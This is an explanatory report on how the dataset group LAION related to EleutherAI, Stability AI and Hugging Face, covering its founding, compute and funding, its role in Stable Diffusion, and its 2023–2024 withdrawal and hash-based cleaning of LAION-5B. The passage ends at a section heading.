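# LAION's relations with Stability AI, EleutherAI and Hugging Face

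## How did LAION begin, and what did it share with EleutherAI?

LAION, short for Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network, is a German non-profit association whose volunteers publish very large datasets for training AI models. Its best-known releases are LAION-400M (August 2021) and LAION-5B (March 2022), two collections of links to captioned images. LAION drew people, machines, money or storage from three other organisations, which raises the question of how independent it remained. EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted to build an open copy of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, and is now a non-profit research institute. Stability AI, a company founded by Emad Mostaque, released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022. Hugging Face is a company that makes machine-learning tools and hosts other people's models and datasets online. The overlap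 with EleutherAI began before LAION existed.

### Pairs, crawls, CLIP and compute

Image generators learn from image-text pairs, each consisting of an image, or a link to one, and the words that accompany it on a web page. A ready source of such words is "alt text", a short description that an author can attach to an image in the page's HTML code for screen readers and for cases where the image fails to load. People don't write alt text for AI training, and some of it is junk, such as strings of keywords meant for search engines.

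Common Crawl, a non-profit, regularly copies web pages in bulk and gives the copies away. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) put a recent snapshot at around 3 billion pages and 300 tebibytes in *LAION-5B*. LAION needed only the smaller metadata files that Common Crawl also publishes, which hold just the links and image tags. LAION's scripts picked out every image with alt text and fetched each one from its original address.

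To remove the junk, LAION used CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in January 2021. CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers (a vector *u*) and a text into another list of the same length (*v*). It is trained to make the two vectors point in similar directions when the text fits the image. The usual measure of fit is cosine similarity, *u·v* / (|*u*||*v*|), which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For LAION-400M, the volunteers dropped every pair that scored below 0.3, a threshold they chose by inspecting samples. For LAION-5B, they lowered it to 0.28 for English text and 0.26 for the rest, and still dropped about 90% of some 50 billion candidates. OpenAI never published the 400 million pairs it used to train CLIP, so unpublished data influenced which pairs LAION kept.

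The last basic term is compute, the processor time that it takes to build a dataset or train a model, mostly on graphics processors (GPUs). Building LAION-400M took little of it. Schuhmann (2021), in *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET*, reported speeds of up to 25 million pairs a day from 100 small download workers and one machine with a single high-end gaming card. At that pace the whole dataset would take about seventeen days. To train their own CLIP models, Schuhmann and his co-authors used between 128 and 400 data-centre GPUs. LAION later needed partners with large clusters because hobbyists could build a dataset on borrowed machines but could not train models that way.

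### From DALL-E to 413 million pairs

Christoph Schuhmann, LAION's co-founder and chairman, is a physics and computer science teacher who learned machine learning from online courses in his spare time. His fullest account of the founding is a devmio magazine interview that MLcon published in June 2023. It is one participant's recollection two years after the events, but documents from the time support its main points.

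In January 2021 OpenAI presented DALL-E, a model that generates images from written descriptions, but did not release it. Schuhmann was "totally shocked by how good it was" and asked on several servers on Discord, a chat service, what it would take to make an open copy. Phil Wang, a programmer known online as lucidrains and admired for implementing new papers within days, had already written the code, called DALLE-pytorch. A few people on Discord had trained it on small datasets, but they did not have enough data. Schuhmann suggested using Common Crawl, proposed a one-gigabyte sample as a test, and wrote a script that extracted images with their alt text and scored each pair with CLIP.

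Two more skilled developers then wrote an efficient version but did not finish it, because they were busy with GPT-J, a language model from EleutherAI. Schuhmann did not name them, but one was probably Aran Komatsuzaki. *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), a paper on how that group works, credits GPT-J to Komatsuzaki and Ben Wang, and in the LAION-5B paper Schuhmann and colleagues thank Komatsuzaki for leading "crawling@home", the predecessor of LAION-400M.

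In the spring Schuhmann started again with what he called "a huge spaghetti code" in Google Colab, a service that runs users' code on Google's machines. A volunteer, who turned out to be 15, wrote a tracker, a server that gave each Colab notebook a gigabyte of Common Crawl to process. The group kept about 50 notebooks running all the time by recruiting helpers and opening extra accounts. The notebooks uploaded their results to Google Drive, which was poorly suited to the job and kept causing problems. Even so, the group had 3 million filtered pairs within a few weeks, more than Google's well-known Conceptual Captions dataset.

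After seeing that number, one person on the server offered 50 virtual machines that stood idle at work, and another offered a spare graphics card. After three months the volunteers had 413 million pairs, over thirty times as many as the 12 million in Google's later version of Conceptual Captions. In the announcement of 20 August 2021, Schuhmann thanked Reddit's "data hoarders" and friends and relatives "that did not know what they were helping with".

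LAION became a legal entity after about 100 people, who knew one another only by their aliases, had built the dataset. Schuhmann proposed forming an association with a bank account. He knew how to set up a small non-profit because he had made a documentary about schools without grades and then taught people how to found such schools.

### Who paid for LAION-400M

Few people gave LAION money. Schuhmann's announcement on LAION's website lists two sponsors, doodlebot.ai and Gentec Data. Richard Vencu, one of LAION's founders, gave Gentec Data as an affiliation in the dataset's paper, *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021). An archived copy of the announcement lists a third sponsor, the file-hosting site the-eye.eu. LAION was also running a public fundraising campaign.

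Neither Stability AI nor Hugging Face is on either list. According to Schuhmann, Hugging Face first wrote to offer support less than an hour after the announcement, and Mostaque approached LAION around the end of 2021, when LAION-5B was nearly 70% complete. LAION had its aim, its method and a widely noticed dataset before either company gave it anything, which matters when judging its independence.

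### People and hosting in common

Komatsuzaki is the strongest personal link between LAION and EleutherAI. He led crawling@home, the first phase of the project, and was the only one of the LAION-400M paper's nine authors to list EleutherAI as an affiliation, alongside LAION and the Georgia Institute of Technology.

Katherine Crowson, who became involved later, was lead author at EleutherAI of the paper on VQGAN-CLIP, an early method for making pictures from text by using CLIP to steer an existing image model. Beaumont (2022), announcing the larger dataset in *LAION-5B*, reported that Crowson and John David Pressman had trained a variant of CLIP on LAION-400M. Crowson then signed the LAION-5B paper for both groups, again as the only author to do so, this time out of sixteen. EleutherAI benefited from the overlap too. In its history of 2022, it recalled that Stella Biderman, one of its leaders,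 had persuaded Komatsuzaki and Crowson to run research projects on its server when activity there was so low that members wondered whether the group was finished.

Phil Wang had ties to both groups, though LAION does not list him as a member. In the first days of January 2021, the month DALL-E appeared, he began work on EleutherAI's server on a copy of AlphaFold2, DeepMind's protein-folding model, according to EleutherAI's first retrospective. He is also a listed author of GPT-Neo, EleutherAI's first language model. The LAION-5B paper thanks him for inspiring LAION and helping to create its community. That seems to be literally true, because the later instructions for his software *DALL-E in Pytorch*, published under the name lucidrains, contain the same Discord invitation that the paper gives for LAION's server. The invitation brought people who came for Wang's code into LAION's chat.

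The two groups also used the same file host, a volunteer archive called The Eye. In an interview for *Episode 3* of the Open Source Initiative's podcast, EleutherAI co-founder Connor Leahy described the host of the Pile, EleutherAI's large text dataset, as "a pirate data hosting service" with an anonymous operator and seemingly endless storage. The transcript gives the host's name as "BI", evidently a mishearing of "The Eye", and Phang and his co-authors thank The Eye among EleutherAI's supporters. LAION sent people to the same site to download LAION-400M, and had to set up its own server when The Eye had technical trouble in December 2021. The Eye's community also ran some of the crawling scripts, and the site later hosted a full copy of LAION-5B.

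### Offshoot or neighbour?

LAION had much in common with EleutherAI, but "offshoot" is too strong a description. *LAION Roars*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of a Bloomberg profile, reports that Schuhmann and two co-founders met on a Discord server for AI enthusiasts, which it does not name, and opened a separate one in March 2021. EleutherAI's server may well have been among those where Schuhmann asked for help. But the group had its own server within about two months of DALL-E's appearance, and most of its members came from outside EleutherAI.

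LAION's *Team* page lists eight founders and founding members, with Komatsuzaki and Crowson further down as ordinary members. Two of the eight, Jenia Jitsev and Mehdi Cherti, work at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre, a German public research facility. Helmholtz's *Artificial intelligence for all* (2023) describes them as co-founders who trained models on Jülich's JUWELS supercomputer. LAION therefore began partly in German public research, independently of EleutherAI.

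EleutherAI's own account is the best evidence that LAION was a parallel effort rather than a spinoff. In its second retrospective, written as it was becoming an institute, EleutherAI listed LAION among "similar organizations" that had risen to prominence. It called the next example, the biology group OpenBioML, a "spinoff", then listed three groups of researchers who had left to start something of their own: Conjecture, CarperAI and MedARC. LAION was famous by then and EleutherAI had every reason to claim some credit for it, so its restraint makes the account more credible. The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* also presents LAION as a parallel effort.

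However, EleutherAI's website lists *LAION-400M* among the group's papers. This probably means only that a member was an author, because EleutherAI generally lists papers on that basis. The second retrospective's highlights include a paper that another collaboration led and one in which EleutherAI, by its own description, "played a minor role".

If "offshoot" fits anything, it fits crawling@home, the unfinished crawler that Komatsuzaki led. LAION as an organisation was a neighbour that shared some residents.

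### Where the two groups differed

In an appendix to their 2022 paper, Phang and colleagues defended the claim that EleutherAI was the only major research lab to work mainly in public view, and contrasted it with LAION. They wrote that LAION had a public Discord server but made "extensive use of private threads" and did a substantial part of its research on a second, entirely private server until the work was ready to show. EleutherAI also had a few closed channels for administration and moderation, but it kept its research channels open to anyone who joined. Phang and his colleagues said they did not mean to dismiss LAION's work and called the difference philosophical.

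They were arguing for their own way of working, so the comparison was bound to favour them. But their claim about the second server is specific, and their group shared members with LAION, so they were in a position to know. The claim also fits poorly with LAION's description of itself, in the LAION-5B announcement, as a grassroots community "that works openly". LAION published its datasets and code, but EleutherAI let outsiders see more of its work in progress.

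The second difference concerned alignment, the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Many of EleutherAI's members saw it as the reason to build large models at all. Phang and his co-authors acknowledged that LAION had done some safety work by releasing a detector for pornographic images, but they saw "little to no focus" there on technical alignment or on the risk that AI could threaten human survival. That seems a fair description of LAION's papers from those years, in which safety means harmful images, bias and privacy.

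Leahy said in his interview that EleutherAI had never wanted everything public all the time, though people often assumed it did. Several groups "vaguely associated with us" did want that, he said, and he strongly disagreed with them. He didn't name them, but LAION is an obvious candidate, given how Schuhmann argued two years after the founding. Schuhmann compared AI to a superpower. If only a few companies and governments had it, he said, everyone else would depend on their goodwill, but if everyone had it, the well-meaning majority could hold the rest in check. Leahy preferred to decide case by case. He thought modest language models were worth releasing because researchers could then study them, but a model far beyond anything known should stay unreleased because no one could say what it might do.

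Schuhmann and Leahy agreed that outsiders need access to find the problems, but they disagreed about whether defence keeps up with attack as systems grow stronger. Schuhmann's argument depends on defence keeping up, and Leahy expected that at some point it would not. Even so, Leahy's remark is weak evidence about LAION in particular, because LAION did not release everything. It kept its ten-terabyte copy of LAION-400M, which included the images, for internal use because of licensing.

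### Common backers, and the years since

By 2023 the two groups had funders in common as well as people. Stability AI hired most of the people on EleutherAI's server who had experience with text-to-image models, and then in 2022 gave what EleutherAI called "critical support" for its revival. When the group set up the EleutherAI Institute in early 2023, LBCI named the main backers in its headline, *Stability AI, Hugging Face and Canva back new AI research nonprofit* (2023). Biderman, who posts on Reddit as StellaAthena, thanked the same three along with the cloud companies CoreWeave and Lambda Labs and the investor Nat Friedman. Shivanshu Purohit, another of the institute's leaders, told The NonProfit Times that non-profit status allowed it to take money from Hugging Face and Stability AI. Foundations joined later. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim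 the A.I. Race* lists Open Philanthropy and the Omidyar Network as funders alongside the two companies.

LAION was therefore not unusual in relying on Stability AI and Hugging Face. EleutherAI, the group most like it, had a different history and stricter views on openness, but turned to the same two firms at about the same time. Open research in AI had few other backers on this scale.

As institutions, the two groups have since pursued separate programmes. EleutherAI's work in 2025 and 2026 includes the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text, and a summer research programme. In December 2026 its website listed three partners: Hugging Face and the University of Edinburgh, with which it founded a coalition on evaluating AI, and the safety organisation FAR.AI. *Breaking the Wall to Democratised AI*, a profile of LAION by Falling Walls, lists Jülich, Hugging Face, the University of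 Washington and Stability AI as LAION's main collaborators. The clearest remaining link between the two groups is through Komatsuzaki and Crowson, whom LAION still listed as members in November 2026.

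## What did Stability AI give LAION, and what did it get?

Emad Mostaque approached LAION on its Discord server around the end of 2021, much as its volunteers had joined. He introduced himself as a former hedge fund manager and offered to pay for computing power with no conditions. The team took him for a kook, according to the Bloomberg profile of Schuhmann that Gulf News carried in 2023. Schuhmann also doubted Mostaque's account of his career, and told MLcon that he was "just some guy from Discord". About four weeks after the offer, LAION got access to cloud GPUs that would normally have cost $9,000 or $10,000.

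Mostaque asked for nothing in return, but he was planning the open-source AI company that became Stability AI and wanted to train its product on LAION's data. He didn't need to bargain for the data, because LAION was going to give it away to everyone.

Mostaque's first delivery of GPUs was large by LAION's standards, worth somewhere between a third and all of the likely cost of LAION-5B. After LAION-400M came out, Schuhmann had told the server that $5,000 would probably pay for a billion image-text pairs. The owner of a text-to-image startup, who later became chief engineer of the image generator Midjourney, promptly agreed to pay. At that price, LAION-5B's 5.85 billion pairs would cost about $29,000, though Schuhmann later spoke of "maybe a budget of $10,000 from donors".

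### How far along was LAION-5B?

In an interview with MLcon, Schuhmann first said that LAION-5B was "just under 70 percent" done when Mostaque got in touch. A little later, while denying that LAION was a satellite of Stability, he said it had been "almost finished". The difference matters because 30% of LAION-5B is about 1.75 billion pairs, more than four times the size of LAION-400M.

The two statements are consistent if the first describes the offer and the second describes the delivery. In the datasheet for LAION-5B, a standard questionnaire about how a dataset was made, Schuhmann and colleagues dated the filtering from September 2021 to January 2022. At an even pace, they would have finished 70% of it by mid-December. GPUs delivered four weeks later would have arrived in mid-January, with nearly 90% of the work done. The even pace is an assumption, but the dates make it unlikely that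 Stability paid for most of the collecting.

After the filtering, the team downloaded the images again on ten machines, which took a week, and then spent another week computing more detailed CLIP vectors on 32 A100s, Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. They also built a search index and scored every image for watermarks and sexual content. They did not say who owned the 32 GPUs, but Stability is a plausible candidate. In the release announcement of March 2022, Beaumont thanked Hugging Face, doodlebot and Stability for computing resources "to produce this dataset", so Stability had some part in making it.

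The datasheet's answer about funding is broader: "This work was sponsored by Hugging Face and Stability AI." The datasheet accompanied a paper that also covered months of model training, so this answer is consistent with Stability's late arrival. In the acknowledgments, Schuhmann and colleagues thanked both companies for "continuous financial support", which suggests regular payments. In the interview, Schuhmann more modestly described "a bit of money", primarily from Hugging Face but also from Stability, and said that most of the support came as cloud compute. Stability evidently gave some cash, but no total is known for the cash or the compute.

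### From one machine to a fifth of a cluster

The training runs that LAION's members documented roughly show how the support grew. In an early one, LAIONIDE, the volunteer Clay Mullis further trained a version of OpenAI's image generator GLIDE on LAION's images. OpenAI had removed people from the training data before releasing that version, so it could not draw them, and Mullis wanted to restore that ability. He trained the first version of LAIONIDE on a single gaming card, which had only enough memory for one image at a time. For the second, Stability lent a machine with eight A100s, and the model went through roughly 25 million pairs. Mullis had finished a third version by the end of March 2022, so the loan came within about three months of the first GPUs.

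LAION then turned to CLIP models, which it trained with open-source software called OpenCLIP. Stability provided 112 A100 GPUs on Amazon's cloud to train the first of these models that used LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B. Beaumont (2022), in *LARGE SCALE OPENCLIP*, announced two much larger models, H/14 and g/14, which he had trained on at least 800 of Stability's GPUs. A still larger model, G/14, followed in January 2023. Wortsman (2023), in *REACHING 80% ZERO-SHOT ACCURACY WITH OPENCLIP*, thanked "Emad and Stability AI" for the compute.

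The teams published either running times or training speeds, which allow an estimate in GPU-hours (one GPU working for one hour):

| CLIP model | Source of compute | GPUs | Estimated GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four models on LAION-400M | JUWELS Booster, Jülich | 128–400 | 64,000 |
| B/32 on LAION-2B | Stability AI | 112 | 23,500 |
| H/14 on LAION-2B | Stability AI | 824 | 210,000–300,000 |
| g/14 on LAION-2B | Stability AI | 800 | 110,000–170,000 |
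| G/14 on LAION-2B | Stability AI | 512–760 | 280,000–295,000 |

Stability's share comes to between 600,000 and 800,000 GPU-hours. At one dollar an hour, a low price for an A100 at the time, that is at least $600,000, or about sixty times the value of the first delivery. The true figure is higher, because this estimate leaves out the many fixes Beaumont tried before finding one that worked when the H/14 and g/14 runs broke down about halfway, as well as everything else LAION's members ran on Stability's machines.

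Schuhmann described the usual arrangement as access to "preemptable" GPUs. Members approved by LAION's core team could use any idle GPUs in Stability's cluster, which had 4,000 GPUs and later 5,600. On such a cluster, scheduling software starts a low-priority job when GPUs are free and stops it when a higher-priority job needs them. The stopped job loses all work since it last saved. This is a nuisance when processing a dataset in small batches, but a bigger problem when training a large model, which needs hundreds of GPUs to work in sync for days.

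For the G/14 run, Wortsman used between 512 and 760 GPUs "depending on availability". To keep the training consistent, every step used about 160,000 pairs regardless of the number of GPUs, so each GPU processed 313 pairs when there were 512 and 211 when there were 760. With fewer GPUs, the speed fell from about 33,000 pairs a second to 24,000.

Giving LAION idle time cost Stability little, since it had to pay for the cluster anyway. The gift was generous, but LAION could not rely on it because the supply depended on how busy Stability was. If Stability's own engineers had needed the whole cluster, LAION's share could have shrunk to nothing without anyone breaking a promise. The largest runs must have had a firmer commitment, though. H/14 used a fifth of a 4,000-GPU cluster for at least eleven days, which Stability is unlikely to have allowed without deciding to.

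### LAION-Aesthetics and Stable Diffusion

In return, Stability got early access to LAION-Aesthetics, a group of subsets of LAION-5B that Schuhmann had selected for visual appeal. He trained a small model to predict, from an image's CLIP vector, how attractive people would find the image on a scale of one to ten. He used it to sort a few hundred thousand images, liked the highest-scoring ones, and ran it on 2.3 billion more. The model could run on an ordinary processor because LAION had already computed the vectors.

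In May 2022 Mostaque told Schuhmann that he wanted to give computing time to Robin Rombach, a student in Heidelberg. Rombach had helped develop latent diffusion, a method that saves a great deal of computing by generating an image in compressed form and then expanding it. Schuhmann got in touch and sent him LAION-Aesthetics, and Rombach's team trained the first prototype of Stable Diffusion on it. Mostaque's contribution was to connect the two and pay for the computing. The team had already used part of LAION-400M for its earlier latent diffusion models.

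Schuhmann and colleagues list four stages in Stable Diffusion's training. A training step is one adjustment of the model after it processes a batch of images.

| LAION subset | Image size in pixels | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en (English captions) | 256 × 256 | 237,000 |
| LAION-High-Resolution | 512 × 512 | 194,000 |
| LAION-Aesthetics, improved version | 512 × 512 | 515,000 |
| The same, with 10% of captions blanked | 512 × 512 | 390,000 |

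LAION supplied the data for every stage, and about two thirds of the training steps used LAION-Aesthetics. Because some captions in the last stage are blank, the model also learns to generate images without a prompt. When someone enters a prompt, the software compares the model's predictions with and without it and exaggerates the difference, so the image follows the prompt more closely.

Stability had LAION-Aesthetics before the public did, and its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* calls the dataset "a soon-to-be-released subset". Stability also helped LAION. According to VentureBeat's *Stable Diffusion creator Stability AI raises 101m funding*, the selection drew on ratings from people testing early versions of Stable Diffusion. Those ratings probably went into the improved version of the selection, since Schuhmann had a working one before Rombach's team trained its prototype. The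 same article reports that Stability trained the model on its 4,000-GPU cluster.

Stability's use of the data is in tension with LAION's own advice. In the datasheet, Schuhmann and his colleagues wrote that "under no circumstance" should anyone put models into production using the dataset as it stood, and they recommended it for research only. Yet the paper also presents Stable Diffusion as evidence of the dataset's worth. Stability told Bloomberg that it had trained on a curated subset, which technically complies with the warning. But LAION had done much of the curation itself by scoring the images for aesthetics, watermarks and sexual content.

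Stability's advantage came from combining LAION's data with Rombach's method and a large cluster, and from releasing the result when Google held back its own image generator, Imagen. Anyone could download LAION-5B, and Google acknowledged using LAION's data for Imagen and another image generator, Parti. Bloomberg's reporters therefore gave the data too much credit when they wrote that Stability was seeking a $4 billion valuation "thanks largely to the data made available by LAION".

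### How OpenCLIP came back to Stability

Stability also benefited from the CLIP models that LAION trained on the company's cluster. An image generator needs a text encoder, which turns the user's prompt into numbers that steer the picture. The first Stable Diffusion used the text half of OpenAI's CLIP. OpenAI had not published its training data, so Stability could not retrain that model from scratch.

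H/14 was a possible replacement. Its text half has 354 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), nearly three times as many as the text half of the largest CLIP model OpenAI released. Without training on the task, H/14 put 78.0% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test, into the right one of 1,000 categories, compared with 76.2% for OpenAI's best CLIP model. In announcing H/14, Beaumont suggested that a better CLIP could improve models like Stable Diffusion, so LAION's volunteers had that use in mind.

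Stability took up the suggestion in Stable Diffusion 2. The model card for version 2.1, which Microsoft hosts in its model catalogue, lists OpenCLIP's H model as the text encoder. It also describes how the developers filtered LAION-5B with LAION's detector for sexual content, which estimates the probability that an image is unsafe. LAION counts images above 0.5 as unsafe in its statistics, but Stability set a stricter limit of 0.1. Stable Diffusion 2 thus relied on LAION for its images, safety filter and text encoder, and LAION had trained the encoder on Stability's GPUs.

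This looks more like joint development than charity. But LAION released H/14 publicly, so Stability's competitors got the same encoder for free.

### People in both organisations

Stability hired two of LAION's researchers, according to Bloomberg, which did not name them. They were probably Richard Vencu and Katherine Crowson. The published version of the LAION-5B paper lists Stability AI as an affiliation for only those two of its sixteen authors.

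Vencu's position matters more for LAION's independence, because Vencu is a founding member. For LAION-5B, Vencu designed the system architecture and set up the infrastructure on Amazon's cloud. In January 2023, Wortsman thanked Vencu for "cluster support" during the G/14 run. It seems, then, that a founder of LAION who also worked for Stability helped LAION's volunteers use Stability's machines. This was convenient for both organizations, but it meant that one person belonged to both the donor and the recipient.

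Crowson was more involved in Stability's product than in running LAION. Stability's launch announcement calls Crowson "our lead generative AI developer" and credits Crowson's work on diffusion models as an influence on Stable Diffusion. The LAION-5B paper lists that work among Crowson's contributions as an author.

Schuhmann took no pay from LAION, kept his teaching job and turned down offers from companies "because I wanted this to stay independent". When the interviewer from MLcon described Rombach as a member of LAION's team and asked whether Stable Diffusion was LAION's model, Schuhmann did not correct the description of Rombach, but he said LAION had nothing to do with managing the model.

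LAION and Stability had so much in common that outsiders confused them. The introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Stability AI's Emad Mostaque and Slow Ventures' Sam Lessin Debate Investing* counts LAION-5B among Stability's own "major dataset releases". Another podcast page, Weights & Biases' *Emad Mostaque*, describes Stability as "a startup and network of decentralized developer communities", which could easily include LAION. Both descriptions are the hosts' words, so they are only weak evidence of how Mostaque himself presented LAION. Schuhmann was answering critics of AI art when he denied that LAION was a "satellite organisation", but his denial also applies to admirers who credited Stability with LAION's dataset.

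### Public supercomputers

LAION also had a large source of compute independent of Stability. LAION's co-founder Jenia Jitsev heads a lab at Jülich, and the group successfully applied for time on JUWELS Booster, the centre's GPU machine. The Gauss Centre for Supercomputing, a German public body, funded that time. LAION trained its first four CLIP models there, and later an L/14 model on LAION-2B. Schuhmann told MLcon that LAION and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, had received 6 million GPU-hours on Summit, then the second-largest supercomputer in the United States.

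The Summit allocation is seven to ten times the Stability total estimated above, but Summit's GPUs were a generation older, and an allocation is only an upper limit on use. Stability's advantage was that in 2022 it could offer more than 800 recent GPUs at once. LAION's largest CLIP models of that year and early 2023 relied on them. Jitsev trained at least one model partly at Jülich and partly on Stability's cluster, according to PaddleNLP's *CLIP-ViT-g-14-laion2B-s34B-b88K*, a copy of the model's documentation.

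Without Stability, LAION would still have had its dataset and a good set of CLIP models. It would probably have trained the largest models later, perhaps not until the Summit grant.

Schuhmann wanted public compute on a much larger scale and called for governments to finance an AI supercomputer, as Tim Smith reported for Sifted. In the MLcon interview, Schuhmann put the price at a billion euros and proposed that anyone could use the machine if reviewers approved the project and the results were open source. LAION still had access to Stability's cluster at the time, which suggests that he did not see one company's spare GPUs as a lasting solution.

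### After Mostaque

The last firm evidence of Stability's support dates from the first half of 2023, when Schuhmann spoke of the cluster in the present tense. Stability later ran short of cash. In March 2024 Mostaque resigned as chief executive and from the board "to pursue decentralized AI", according to Stability AI's *News & Updates*. New investors and a new chief executive, Prem Akkaraju, followed. Neither organisation is known to have announced an end to the support. The arrangement relied on spare capacity, so it may have faded as idle GPUs became scarce, but there is no direct evidence of that.

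By late 2026, LAION and Stability had no visible working relationship, though a private arrangement could still exist. In November, LAION asked supporters on its homepage for "funds, compute, or storage" and did not mention Stability there. In early December, its *News & releases* mentioned a collaboration with the chipmaker Intel but none with Stability. LAION has kept operating despite any support it lost, and has since released a video dataset of some 13 million hours and a large audio collection.

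## What does LAION depend on Hugging Face for?

Schuhmann recalled that Hugging Face offered LAION help within an hour of the LAION-400M announcement, about four months before Mostaque did. He told MLcon that Hugging Face then gave some money and LAION started on LAION-5B. Filtering for that dataset began in September 2021, so the money probably came within weeks of the offer.

The amount Hugging Face gave LAION is unknown, and accounts differ on how often it gave. The Bloomberg profile in Gulf News mentions only "a one-off donation in 2021", but LAION's members described continuing support. They knew LAION's finances better than Bloomberg's reporters did, so Hugging Face probably gave more than once. Bloomberg may have meant only the first donation.

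Hugging Face's first gift was a few thousand dollars if Schuhmann's figure of $10,000 from donors included every gift for LAION-5B and half of it came from the future Midjourney engineer.

In the appendix to the LAION-5B paper, Schuhmann and colleagues also credit Hugging Face with "computing support", but don't say how much or for what. LAION trained its large CLIP models at Jülich and on Stability's cluster, so it probably used Hugging Face's machines for smaller jobs. LAION has relied more on Hugging Face's storage, and for longer.

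### What the host holds

LAION-5B is a very long table. According to Schuhmann and colleagues, each row has an ID number, the image's web address, caption, height and width, the CLIP similarity score, and two scores between 0 and 1, one for sexual content and one for watermarks. The images stay on the websites where LAION found them. The addresses and captions take up about 800 gigabytes, which fits on one solid-state drive.

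According to the datasheet, Hugging Face hosted the table, The Eye hosted the CLIP vectors (9 terabytes) and backups, and LAION maintained the contents.

Hugging Face can put such a table behind a login, take it offline or close the account that published it. It can't delete the linked images or the copies of the table that people have already downloaded. It also can't stop websites from removing images, which makes the corresponding rows useless for training. LAION warned from the start that it could not offer an archive of the images or guarantee that they would stay online.

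### The withdrawal of December 2023

In the April 2023 Bloomberg profile, Schuhmann said he was unaware of any child nudity in LAION's data, though he admitted he had not reviewed it in great depth. He said he would remove the links immediately if anyone notified him of such content.

Eight months later David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse online, reported 3,226 suspected links to child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, of which outside organisations had validated 1,008. LAION (2024) wrote that on 19 December 2023 it took down every accessible copy it knew of, along with the datasets derived from LAION-5B, and that it urged users to delete or clean their own copies. It also complained that it had heard of the findings from Bloomberg one day before publication, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. Earlier warning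 would have let LAION remove the links sooner.

LAION described the takedown as its own decision. It mentioned Hugging Face only as the host of the later, cleaned version, and didn't suggest that the company forced the withdrawal or took part in the repair. Hugging Face didn't need to do either, because organisations can delete the datasets they publish there.

Deleting the table stopped new downloads from LAION's own pages, but people had already downloaded it thousands of times, according to Bloomberg. Neither LAION nor its host could recall those copies.

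### How LAION cleaned the data

The repair took more than eight months. LAION worked with Thiel and two organisations that track abuse images, the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. They supplied hashes, which are short codes computed from files. Identical files have the same hash, so LAION could look for known abuse images without opening any image or visiting any link.

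This was possible because LAION had computed hashes for LAION-5B's images in early 2023 for a different purpose. Nicholas Carlini and other security researchers had shown that an attacker could poison a dataset of links by changing the images behind the links. A stored hash lets a user check whether an image has changed since LAION computed the hash.

| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
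|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2.2 million | 18 |
| David Thiel, Stanford | 3,114 | 1,714 |

LAION counted 2,236 matches in all. The figures in the table add up to 2,861, so some links must have matched more than one list. LAION called 2,236 an upper bound and argued that it refuted claims of many thousands of such links. Thiel had found 1,008 links that still worked, so LAION estimated that about 1,228 were already dead.

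The bound is weaker than it sounds because it covers only material that the partner organisations already knew about in July 2024, and because a hash of this kind changes completely if someone resizes or re-saves the image. LAION's statement that the new version is free of *known* links is well supported, but nobody knows how many unknown ones it contains. Thiel's count of suspected links was about a thousand higher than LAION's bound.

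LAION seems to have seen this weakness, because it also removed rows that matched no hash. Nearly all the matches had scored above 0.99 on its detector for sexual content, and none had scored below 0.95. For Re-LAION-5B-research, it therefore removed about 65 million rows that scored above 0.95 and had a suspicious keyword in their text. For Re-LAION-5B-research-safe, it lowered the threshold to 0.45 to remove most pornography as well, and reported removing 176 million rows. It also deleted links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might expose children's private information. Human Rights Watch had listed 399 links, but LAION could confirm the problem for only some.

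People who still held the old LAION-5B could clean it by deleting whatever was missing from the new table. Comparing the two doesn't give them a list of illegal images, because the few thousand suspect links are mixed in with tens of millions of harmless ones.

### The gate on Hugging Face

LAION released both versions on Hugging Face on 30 August 2024 under gated access, which required users to state their affiliation and consent to using the data for research, knowing it might contain explicit or distressing material. No later change to these terms is known. Each version has three parts: English, other languages, and text with no clear language. All six parts were still on Hugging Face more than a year later, in collections that LAION last updated in October 2025.

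Most users seem to want English. Hugging Face listed about 12,100 downloads for the English part of the safer version and 158 for the part in other languages. The English part of the less filtered version had 4,650.

LAION now controls access to its best-known dataset mainly through a gate that runs on Hugging Face's accounts and servers. The gate is a fairly weak control because LAION published the data under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to redistribute it and use it commercially, although LAION strongly advises against industrial use. A researcher who gets through the gate can therefore lawfully post the table elsewhere without one. The licence also protects LAION if its relationship with Hugging Face breaks down, since anyone with a copy may republish the data.

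### Shared projects

LAION and Hugging Face shared volunteers before there was a LAION dataset to host. DALL-E Mini, a small open image generator, began in July 2021 at a community event that Hugging Face ran with Google. Its developers did not train it on LAION data, but they invited contributors to join them on LAION's Discord server.

OpenAssistant was much closer to one. LAION started it as an open alternative to ChatGPT, and Andreas Köpf was the lead author of its paper. More than 13,500 volunteers wrote and rated conversations to train a model as a helpful assistant. In April 2023 they published 161,443 messages in 35 languages on Hugging Face. The same month, Hugging Face launched HuggingChat, a free chat service that first ran OpenAssistant's model, which was built on Meta's LLaMA. This gave LAION's volunteers a public audience that they would have struggled to pay for, and Hugging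 Face a chat model it didn't have to train. HuggingChat later moved on to other models.

Since then LAION has continued to use Hugging Face for current work as well as storage. Its collections there include models that match sounds with text, the OpenCLIP models, and EmoNet, a set of tools for recognising emotions. In June 2026, Schuhmann's profile page, Hugging Face's *Christoph Schuhmann*, showed that he had updated two LAION voice-acting datasets within the previous few hours.

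Some of LAION's newer work has the same design as LAION-5B. LAION describes LAION-DISCO-12M as 12 million links to public YouTube samples with metadata, so a host would again need to store only a table. But for LAION's voice recordings, a host has to store the audio itself, and LAION could not rebuild it from links if Hugging Face removed it.

### Criticism from Hugging Face's staff

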